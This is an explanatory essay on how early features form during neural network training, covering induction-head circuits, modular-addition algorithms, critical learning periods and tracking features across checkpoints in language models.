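Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 language models with up to 13 billion weights through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, or 1 to 3 billion in the smallest models. In the same window, the models' ability to use earlier text, measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, one model became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

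One-layer models went through none of this, but they differ from deeper models in many ways. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a single layer has what an induction head needs. In their "smeared key" models, each head uses

new key at j = m · key at j + (1 − m) · key at j − 1

where *m* is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. If *m* is 0, the key at "Street" is simply the key for "Marlow", and step 1 above is unnecessary. With this change, a one-layer model did learn to use earlier text, and a two-layer model learned to do so sooner than its unmodified twin.

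This is strong evidence that induction needs previous-token information, and that part of the usual delay occurs because an early head must first learn to supply it. But the early feature can take different forms. Olsson and colleagues found signs of another mechanism in GPT-2, which adds each token's position to the residual stream. In this mechanism, the early head at position 40 attends to the previous "Marlow" and copies its position, 7. The induction head shifts this by one and attends to position 8. Both mechanisms continue the sequence equally well, but the early head attends to the preceding token in the first and to an earlier copy of the current token in the second. The models in the main study couldn't use the second mechanism because they don't add positions to the residual stream. Architecture therefore helps determine which early feature a model uses for induction.

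Whether induction heads form also depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur in the training text and how reliably the second token follows the first, as Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They found that a simple equation using batch size and context length predicts when the heads form, whatever the size of the model. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) describes models trained on artificial sequences. In these models, one first-layer head copies the token one place back, another copies the token two places back, and the second layer matches on both. The trained heads were nearly identical to those in a hand-designed solution. If early features form because later layers use them, we would expect an extra early head when the model matches on an extra token, although the token two places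 back also helps to predict the next token directly.

Induction heads, the later half of the circuit, also matter in larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), silencing all the induction heads reduced performance on artificial token sequences to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and severely impaired it in a model with 3 billion. Silencing the same number of other heads did little or no harm.

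### Holding parts of the circuit fixed during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened on two-layer models while induction heads were forming. The models saw two handwritten characters, each followed by one of five labels, and then had to label a third character that matched one of the first two. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the models had to find the right one in the current sequence. For a long time they only guessed between the two labels shown, with 50% accuracy. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

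Three of the eight first-layer heads attended to the previous token. Singh and colleagues deleted the output of these three in a trained model. Accuracy was still 99.85% when they kept the second layer's attention weights from before the deletion, but fell to 69.87% when they recomputed those weights without the three heads. The second layer therefore uses these heads to compute its attention weights, and hardly at all for the content it copies.

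The researchers used a method they call clamping to see how the model's parts affect one another's learning. They trained the model repeatedly with some of its activations held at ideal values from the start.

| Held at ideal values | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One early head's attention to the previous token | Everything after that | Much the same |
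| All of the early head's work | Matching, and copying the label to the output | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying to the output | Early head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Early head's work and copying to the output | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
| Early head's work and matching | Copying to the output | Smooth decline |

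Fixing the early head's attention on the right token hardly helped, because the model still had to copy the token, find the copy and match it. Clamping the early head's entire computation helped much more. Some of that gain may come from the clamp itself, which kept the copied token separate from the token already at that position and so made the copy easier to read.

Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a small model in which three parts multiply together. With single numbers in place of their vectors, the loss is ½(1 − *abc*)², and gradient descent gives

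rate of change of a = bc(1 − abc)

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the strengths of the early head, the matching and the copying to the output. If all three start at 0.1, *a* grows at a rate of about 0.01. If *a* starts at 0.1 but *b* and *c* are already 1, it grows at 0.9, ninety times as fast. Each part learns slowly until the others work, as with the paired weights described earlier.

In this model, the early head gets almost no signal to help with induction until the later parts have begun to form. This supports the production claim, because the signal passes through the later parts and depends on them. The clamps provide little evidence about this dependence, because they mostly fix the early part and let the later parts learn. The run in the last row could test it, because the second layer's attention is already ideal in that run and the early heads can't improve it. If previous-token heads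 still formed, they would need another explanation.

Two further runs by Singh and colleagues show that an early head can attend to the right token and still be of limited use. In one, they made every first-layer head attend to the previous token, and learning slowed severely, probably because some of those heads normally help to copy labels. In the other, they froze the first layer at weights from a trained model. The second layer learned much faster if that model had started from the same random weights as the new one. Both kinds of frozen layer copy the previous token, but they write it in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer has to learn which direction to read.

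### Whether the early head is useful on its own

Singh and colleagues assume that neither head lowers the loss without the other. This is doubtful for the early head in ordinary text. For example, many tokens can follow "well", but after "as well", another "as" is likely. A previous-token head can pass information about the first "as" directly to the output. Some one-layer models contain a head that attends mainly to the current or previous token, even though they have no later heads.

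A previous-token head could help a little even in the character-labelling task. The token before the final character is one of the two labels shown, and it is the correct label half the time. A model that gives it a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among the other four labels has an average loss of 1.39 nats, compared with 1.61 for guessing among all five. Dividing the probability equally between the two labels shown reduces the loss much further, to 0.69. Singh and colleagues found that the first layer directly lowered the loss before the induction heads formed, but no longer did so by the end. However, they measured all eight first-layer heads together, so the previous-token heads may not have been responsible.

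The order of learning gives mixed evidence. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) divides the training of a small language model into stages. The model first learned which tokens commonly follow which, then learned longer common sequences, then formed previous-token heads, and then induction heads. One would expect this order if previous-token heads were useful by themselves.

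Bietti and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a simplified two-layer model. They froze the embeddings and the weights that the first head uses to copy tokens at random values, so this head only had to learn where to attend. Random copying weights work because, in a high-dimensional space, they send each token in a new direction almost perpendicular to all the others, which a later layer can learn to recognise. The second layer learned which tokens to output while attention was still spread evenly over the text, and the heads learned where to attend afterwards. The later layer had therefore learned something useful before the early head formed, as the explanation from later use requires.

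The two findings may be compatible. A second-layer head that has learned what to output but not where to attend is not yet an induction head, so a record of recognisable heads would miss it, but it could still be sending the first layer an informative signal.

### Preparing for later tokens

A previous-token head can get its error signal from the next-token prediction, if it helps with that directly, or from later in the text, if it supplies information to an induction head. In the second case, copying "Marlow" to position 8 improves a prediction only at position 40. Blocking the signals from later positions would therefore remove the second use but leave the first.

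In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tried to separate two reasons why a model's activity at one position often helps it predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something at that position that is useful only later. In what they call breadcrumbs, it computes what the next prediction needs, and the same information also helps later. They used myopic training, which stops errors at later positions from changing what earlier positions compute but still lets later positions read it. The difference in performance between ordinary and myopic training, the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching contributes.

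Ordinary training produced pre-caching, in which a model computes features that are useful only for predicting later tokens, on an artificial task that can't be solved without it. On natural language, models as small as GPT-2 showed much less pre-caching. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation, in which the features that help predict the next token also help predict later ones. Pre-caching became more important as models grew, and it was no longer negligible in the larger ones.

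This result weakens one version of the explanation from later use, at least for small models. Most of what these models compute at a position seems to form without a training signal from the later predictions that also use it, and the previous-token head could be an example. But the myopia gap is an average over all predictions, so it might hide a few features that do depend on later positions. A more direct test would be to look for induction circuits in a myopically trained model. If it had previous-token heads and induction heads that used them, the previous-token heads must have formed because they helped predict the next token at their own position. Myopic training keeps the signal from later layers at the same position, so it can't show whether early layers need that signal.

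How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses the activity in layers before the output into a short code and measures how much information the code carries about future tokens. For text generated by a formal grammar, the information declined steadily with distance and mainly concerned the next few tokens. On a long path-finding task, it stayed comparatively high for tokens further ahead. The measure doesn't identify which training signal produced the information, so it can't distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs.

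### Waves in modular addition

Embeddings are the earliest features, and in modular addition the reason for their form is clear enough to check by hand. Modular addition wraps around like a 12-hour clock, on which 8 + 6 = 2. Networks that learn it often represent each number *a* by the waves cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is a whole number of turns divided by the modulus. These are single-frequency waves like those in Tian's theory.

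Waves are useful because of two identities:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)  
sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

A network that can multiply the entries of two embeddings can therefore compute the wave for the sum. On the clock, *w* is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the angle for 2. The network does not need to subtract 12, because a full turn leaves a wave unchanged.

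Researchers call this procedure the Clock algorithm, and the wave-like embeddings seem well suited to it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks very similar to those known to use it often use a different algorithm, Pizza, with much the same circular embeddings. In the Pizza algorithm, the network adds the two embeddings instead of multiplying their entries. For 8 and 6, the average of the two points on the circle lies in the direction of 7, halfway between them. Doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on the clock. The average of 1 and 1 lies at 1, directly opposite 7, and doubling that also gives 2. The later layers therefore have to give the same answer for opposite directions, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the circle, like slices of a pizza.

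Unlike the Clock, the Pizza algorithm works less well when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, because their average gets shorter. For 9 and 3, the average is exactly zero, so it has no direction. Using waves of several frequencies helps, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

As Zhong and colleagues varied the networks' width and the strength of their attention, the networks switched sharply between the two algorithms. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. Someone who saw only the embeddings couldn't tell which algorithm the later layers used, and might well conclude that the waves were there for the multiplication.

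The way later layers use early features could still explain those features if the explanation relies only on what the Clock and Pizza algorithms share. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they share a great deal. In a Pizza network working modulo 59, one group of neurons had waves with 15 peaks, spaced about 59/15 = 3.93 apart, so a neuron that responded strongly to some number also responded strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together pick out one. Clock networks do the same, and after a relabelling of the numbers the Pizza neurons looked almost identical to simpler ones. On this account, both kinds of network need features that repeat at regular intervals, and waves provide them. But that need comes from the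 arithmetic itself, so it may reflect the inputs and labels as much as the later layers.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

Large language models also learn an early feature that resembles these waves. When text has a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line will end using only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, does this.

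The model keeps a count of the characters in the current line by adding up token lengths. Gurnee and colleagues found that it represents this count as a position along a curve that occupies only a few dimensions of its activity. Sparse features, each active for a certain range of counts, divide the curve into stretches. The researchers compare these features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a certain place. Attention heads then twist the curve.

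Suppose a model represents the character count *x* and the line width *y* as angles *wx* and *wy* on a circle. The dot product of an attention head's query and key can then be cos(*wx* − *wy*), which is largest when the line is exactly full. If the head first rotates one of them by 5*w*, the result is largest when five characters remain. Several heads with different rotations could therefore estimate the space left, which the model can compare with the length of the next word. Using a single number for each quantity would be simpler, but the product of two such numbers grows whenever either one grows, whether or not they are close.

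The count is a good candidate for an early feature that exists because of its later use. It helps predict the next word almost entirely by indicating whether that word fits on the line. The previous-token head is easier to explain as a by-product of something else, because it also helps with ordinary predictions.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes how such a count forms in a small model trained on artificial text with a single line width. The curve appeared at the same time as accurate prediction of line breaks. Removing the part of the activity that later held the count had no effect early in training, but had a growing effect as the curve formed. The feature and its use developed together, as the multiplying parts do in Singh and colleagues' small model, so the timing doesn't show that either caused the other. A stronger test would keep the line breaks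 in the text but exclude the model's predictions of them from the loss. The count shouldn't form under those conditions if it exists only because the model uses it to place line breaks.

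## What the course of training reveals about early features

The small model that learned to break lines learned to count characters at the same time as it learned to use the count. Researchers could see this only because they had saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, at intervals during training. The final weights alone don't show what formed first, or what a feature did when it formed.

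### Leftovers, side effects and preconditions

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra criticised explanations based only on the finished network. She compared them to just-so stories such as "How the Leopard Got His Spots", which explain a trait by its purpose rather than by how it developed. A structure in a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having lost its function during training, or it may be a side effect that never had one. It may also have been needed for something else to develop, as light sensing was for complex eyes, even if what depended on it has since changed.

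Biologists had this argument decades earlier. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues for assuming that natural selection had shaped each trait for its present use. Their best-known example was the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering triangular surfaces where round arches meet under a dome. Any dome on round arches has these surfaces, but the mosaics at St Mark's fit them so well that the architect might seem to have made the surfaces for the mosaics.

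An edge filter could be a spandrel in this sense if the images and the learning procedure produce it and later layers then use it. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding shows that this is possible, since it produced edge filters without any later layers.

Leftover features are less likely to last in networks trained with weight decay. If a feature no longer affects the loss, its weights receive no error signal, and weight decay shrinks them at every step. If they shrink by 0.1% per step, they halve about every 700 steps. A useless feature would vanish early in a 150,000-step run at that rate, but it could survive a short run with weak decay.

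Saphra restated her case in a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. She said that most researchers ask how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. As an example, she said that performance improved when researchers prevented class-selective neurons from developing during training, even though these neurons look essential. This result goes further than the ablations by Morcos and colleagues because it shows that a network can do without selective neurons from the start.

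She also argued that ablation at the end of training isn't enough, because silencing a neuron may do damage for reasons unrelated to its supposed role. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should arise together during training, and across many runs, networks with one should tend to have the other.

### The order in which layers settle

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compared each layer during training with its final version. The method records every neuron's responses to a set of images and keeps the combinations of neurons that account for 99% of the variation in the layer's responses. It then pairs combinations from the two versions so that each pair correlates as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations. In a convolutional network and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, lower layers generally settled into their final form before higher ones, except at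 the very top of the network.

Raghu and colleagues used this pattern to save computation. They stopped updating the layers in order, at equal intervals, so in a ten-layer network the first layer would stop after a tenth of training and the second after two tenths. Accuracy on new images seemed to improve.

The similarity score may make a first layer look more settled than it is. A window of three by three pixels in three colours contains 27 values. If a layer has at least 27 filters with random weights, weighted sums of their responses before rectification can almost always reproduce the responses of any trained filters. The score ignores such re-weighting, so it could be close to 1 before the layer had learned anything. Rectification and the removal of weak combinations should lower the score, but by an uncertain amount. The freezing experiment doesn't have this problem, but it can't show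 that the frozen filters were in their final form, because later layers can adapt to imperfect ones.

Later studies have found the same order but disagree about its cause. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) cites reports of it from 2019 and 2022 and lists several explanations. The loss may vary more smoothly with the early layers' weights, which would let them converge quickly. The other explanations don't imply that the early layers have converged. These layers may stay close to their starting point, or the error signal may fade as the loss falls, so that they stop learning before they reach their best state.

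The order has exceptions besides the top layers. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained AlexNet, the first layer almost stopped changing, then improved again once the other layers began to learn. In Bietti and colleagues' simplified language model, the second layer learned what to output before the first layer's attention head learned where to attend.

Where early layers do settle first, the finished later layers can't have shaped the early features they use, so a simple version of the explanation from later use must be wrong. Suppose the first layer settles after 20 epochs and the later layers after 80. Gradient descent computes each update from the network's current weights, so an edge filter in the first layer can't have formed in response to a curve detector that appeared 60 epochs later.

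However, every update to the first layer during those 20 epochs depended on an error signal that had passed through the later layers in their current state, which might have been nearly random in the first epoch and quite capable by the tenth. If a half-trained later layer already separated fur from metal, for example, the error signal passing through it could strengthen first-layer filters that sharpen the distinction. The order in which the layers settled therefore does not rule out an influence from half-trained later layers.

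### Blurred images early in training

If the final objective determined what a network learned, a temporary disturbance early in training shouldn't matter, as long as training continued for long enough afterwards. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, tested this by imitating cataracts. They shrank CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 8 pixels wide and enlarged them again, which destroyed the fine detail. They trained a convolutional network on these images for some number of epochs, then on clear images for 160 more.

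Networks that trained on blurred images before switching to clear ones were permanently less accurate if the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, with up to three times the normal error. All the networks had the same architecture, the same final objective and the same number of epochs on clear images, so the final objective didn't determine the result. Forty epochs of blur did the most harm when they began around epoch 30, in the middle of the period of rapid learning, and little or none when they began much later.

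Other disturbances had different effects:

- Turning the images upside down, or permuting the labels, left no lasting damage.
- Replacing every image with random noise did some lasting damage, but less than the blur did.

Noise did less damage than blur, so lost training time can't explain blur's effect. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learned from blurred images that fine structure doesn't exist, but learned nothing about photographs from noise. An upside-down photograph has much the same edges and textures as an upright one, so early features learned from it remain useful.

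This seems to point to the first layer. Each update to a filter is a weighted sum of image patches, so blurred patches can add almost no sensitivity to fine detail. But when Achille and colleagues looked for the damage, they found most of it higher up. They measured how much each layer's weights mattered to the predictions with the trace of the Fisher information,

tr F = average of ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²

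where *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability the network gives to label *y* for image *x*, the gradient is with respect to the layer's weights, and the labels are drawn from the network's own predictions. The value is large when small changes to the weights would change the predictions a lot. A normally trained network relied mostly on its middle layers. After a long period of blur, it relied more on its higher layers, and the middle ones stayed underdeveloped even once the images were clear. The lowest layers were "virtually untouched".

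The experiment is therefore good evidence that training history matters, but weaker evidence about edge filters. Fisher information measures how strongly a layer's weights affect the network's output, not what its filters detect, so a first layer could lose its finest filters without changing this measure. Comparing the filters directly would show whether they changed.

Achille and colleagues also offer a reason why the damage lasts. Increasing weight decay made the critical period longer and less sharp. They think this is partly because weight decay limits how much the higher layers can change to compensate for the deficit, which leaves more for the lower layers to learn. On this account, later layers that adapt to a poor early feature can preserve it by removing the error that would otherwise have corrected it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's correction, the upper layer also removes part of the error,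 but this improves the lower layer because that part was distorting it.

Damage was worse in deeper networks, and a ResNet had a sharper critical period than the plain network, even though its shortcuts help the error signal reach the early layers. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) later reported that in networks with two input pathways, too, longer periods of blur did more harm and deeper networks had greater permanent impairment.

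### Features tracked across checkpoints

To follow individual features through training, researchers have to recognise the same feature in different checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes many checkpoints at once. If *x* is a token in its context and *a*(*x*, *t*) is a layer's activity at checkpoint *t*, then

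a(x, t) ≈ b(t) + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ(t)

All checkpoints share the strengths *fᵢ*(*x*), but each has its own directions *dᵢ*(*t*). If a feature doesn't exist yet at some checkpoint, the penalty on activity pushes its direction there towards zero length. The length of *dᵢ*(*t*) therefore tracks how the feature grows and fades.

Ge and colleagues applied this method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They found two main kinds of feature. One kind existed in the random starting weights, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. The other began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before then, the models had mostly learned how common each token is and which token tends to follow which. This fits Saphra's remark that language models early in training resemble simple word-sequence statistics.

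The features present from the start are plausibly left over from initialization. They existed before training signals from later layers could shape them, and they faded as training went on. The features that formed around step 1,000 seem different, because most features that emerged during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Eleven of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 1,000, so a feature that formed then and lasted to the end would appear in only 66%. Most of these features must therefore have survived for nearly all of the remaining training.

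A feature that lasts through training can still change its role. Ge and colleagues traced how the smaller model chooses "are" rather than "is" after "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark the intervening phrase or its end came later. Three of the features were each the largest contributor to the right answer at different points in training. Someone who examined only the last checkpoint would identify the largest contributor at that point and could easily miss the features that had contributed most earlier.

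In the larger model, previous-token features arose mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Previous-token heads also form before induction heads, but this order doesn't settle whether previous-token features form because they support induction or because they are immediately useful on their own. Both of Ge and colleagues' crosscoders used a middle layer, so they don't show when features near the input formed.

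Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, included earlier layers. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of four layers at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and matched features whose activity on the same text correlated at 0.5 or more. They called a feature persistent if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the first. Pythia-160M had 51 persistent features, 29 of them in layer 2, and Pythia-410M had 49.

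The smaller model had 73% of its persistent features by step 1,000, and the larger model had 59%. At that step, the smaller model's loss was still above 5 nats, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training. About a third of the persistent features were already weakly active in the random starting weights. The definition of a persistent feature exaggerates how early these features form, because a feature must be stable in four of the checkpoints, which excludes any that first appeared after step 40,000. But the definition doesn't require a feature to be present by step 1,000.

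Stecher and colleagues then removed all the persistent features at once and measured the rise in loss. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of two other kinds of feature. They also arranged the features in a hierarchy, ranking a feature higher if the tokens that activate it include those that activate many other features. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, with 95% intervals.

| Features removed together | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
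|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Same rank, not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Lowest rank, equally often active | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Removing persistent features raised the loss most in both models, although in the smaller model the interval overlaps with that for non-persistent features. Nearly all of the smaller model's increase came from 19 features that were hard to interpret, many of which respond to broken characters and fragments of text encoding. Removing the other 32, which had readable descriptions, raised the loss by only 0.001 nats, perhaps because other features carry the same information.

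Stecher and colleagues found that at step 1,000, the persistent features already responded to much the same tokens as at the end of training, but the directions in which they wrote their output to the layer's activity were nearly unrelated to the final ones. When the researchers put the step-1,000 directions back into the finished models, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, about as much as when they removed the features altogether.

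This suggests that what these features detect settles while the later layers still perform poorly, and that the features and the later layers then adapt to each other. The old directions would fail even if they had once worked well, because the later layers had adapted to the new ones. Singh and colleagues saw something similar when a new second layer had difficulty using the outputs of a first layer trained from a different starting point. Stecher and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and it doesn't show which signal selected the features in the first thousand steps.

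### Pushing one layer during training

Tracking a network during training shows which parts change together, but it is easier to identify a cause by changing one part and watching the others. In *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, Lee (2026) did this with whole layers. Lee trained five-layer networks on addition modulo 113, using 512 networks for each of two optimisers, the widely used AdamW and a version of gradient descent with added noise.

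At many points in training, Lee copied a network, pushed one layer of the copy over 32 updates, and trained the copy beside the original under identical conditions. Any later difference between them came from the push. The push raised the layer's stable rank,

r = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

where the σ are the strengths of the patterns that make up the layer's weights, starting with the strongest. Strengths of 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 3, while 3, 1 and 1 give 1.22, because one pattern dominates. Lee measured how much the stable rank of each other layer changed in response, relative to the change in the pushed layer, and averaged the responses of each pair of layers in both directions.

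Early in training, the responses were weak and had no stable order. Later they grew stronger, and on average neighbouring layers responded to each other most, layers two apart less and layers three apart least. If the three averages were ordered at random, this order would appear about one time in six. When Lee measured the response 511 steps after the push began, 30.3% of the AdamW networks had this order for pushes up to step 15,000, and 99.6% had it for pushes from step 60,000 on. With the noisy optimiser, the share rose from 26.1% to 92.1%, although only 165 networks trained steadily enough to count.

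Layers consistently respond more to their neighbours, but not always by much. In the AdamW networks late in training, the response was 6.9% between layers 2 and 3 and 6.4% between layers 2 and 4. Layer 5 responded less to every layer, which makes the average fall faster with distance. In pairs that include layer 5, the response fell only from 3.1% for its neighbour to 2.7% for the layer three away.

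Lee traced most of the immediate response to the shared output error. Changing one layer changes the network's output and therefore the error, which alters the next update of every other layer. Layers that affect the output in similar ways therefore respond to each other most. Neighbouring layers come to affect the output in similar ways because the strongest output pattern of one becomes the strongest input pattern of the next. Weight decay helps align them by removing patterns that only one of the two has, much as it reduces the imbalance between layers in linear networks.

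This supports the idea that early and later layers shape each other while they learn. It also suggests the influence starts weak, which would matter if early features form while it is weak. But Lee left the first layer out of the analysis because its input never changes during training. With AdamW, the first pushes came at step 4,000, after the other layers had lost most of their random structure. Averaging the two directions hides whether a later layer influences an earlier one more than the reverse. Stable rank measures how evenly a layer's weight is spread over its patterns, so a layer could keep the same stable rank while replacing every feature.

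### How checkpoints can test an explanation from later use

It is still worth asking what later layers do with a feature, despite Saphra's criticism. She accepts that some claims need no history, since people knew that eyes see long before they knew how eyes evolved. Examining a trained network is also an easy way to find hypotheses. Schubert and colleagues could propose that high-low frequency detectors form to help boundary neurons only because they had traced the weights connecting the two. But the proposal should be tested before anyone treats it as established.

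Saphra gives an example from her own work, in which her co-authors had found that text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. Training might have trapped each model in its cluster, or one cluster might have contained slower models that would eventually move to the other. The finished models were consistent with both explanations. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly fixed in it, although some others moved to the better cluster.

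A similar test for the high-low frequency detectors could go as follows.

1. State the prediction in advance. If the boundary neurons cause the detectors to form, the part of the error signal that passes through those neurons should push the detectors' weights towards their final values while the detectors are forming.
2. Train the network from several random starts and save checkpoints often, especially early on.
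3. At each checkpoint, use artificial textures to measure how well the detectors and the boundary neurons are tuned, and record the weights between them.
4. Split each update to a detector's weights according to the neuron in the next layer that its error signal came through. With plain gradient descent, these parts add up exactly to the whole update. For each part, compute

   progress = part of update · (final weights − current weights)

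5. Return to a checkpoint from just before the detectors form and continue training from it in three copies. Leave the first alone. In the second, block the error signal from the future boundary neurons to the detectors, but let activity pass upwards as usual. In the third, block the signal from an equal number of other neurons with similarly strong connections.
6. Repeat the comparison for every random start.

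As an example of the fourth step, suppose a detector's two weights are currently (0.1, 0.1) and will end at (1, −1). The difference is (0.9, −1.1). If the part of the update that came through the boundary neurons is (0.02, −0.02), its progress is 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04. If the part that came through all the other neurons is (0.01, 0.02), its progress is 0.009 − 0.022 = −0.013. At this checkpoint, the boundary neurons would be moving the detector towards its final form and the others would be moving it away.

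If the detectors formed just as well in the second copy as in the first, they would not need the signal from the boundary neurons to form. If they formed late or not at all in the second copy but normally in the third, that would be strong evidence for the explanation from later use. The researchers would also need to check whether other neurons in the second copy had become boundary neurons and begun sending the same signal, and if so, block that signal too.

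The tuning measurements from the third step aren't enough to settle the question. Even if the detectors were well tuned before any boundary neuron was recognisable, the neurons that later became boundary neurons might already have been sending them a useful signal. As with the character count, if the detectors and boundary neurons improved together, the timing wouldn't show which drove the other.
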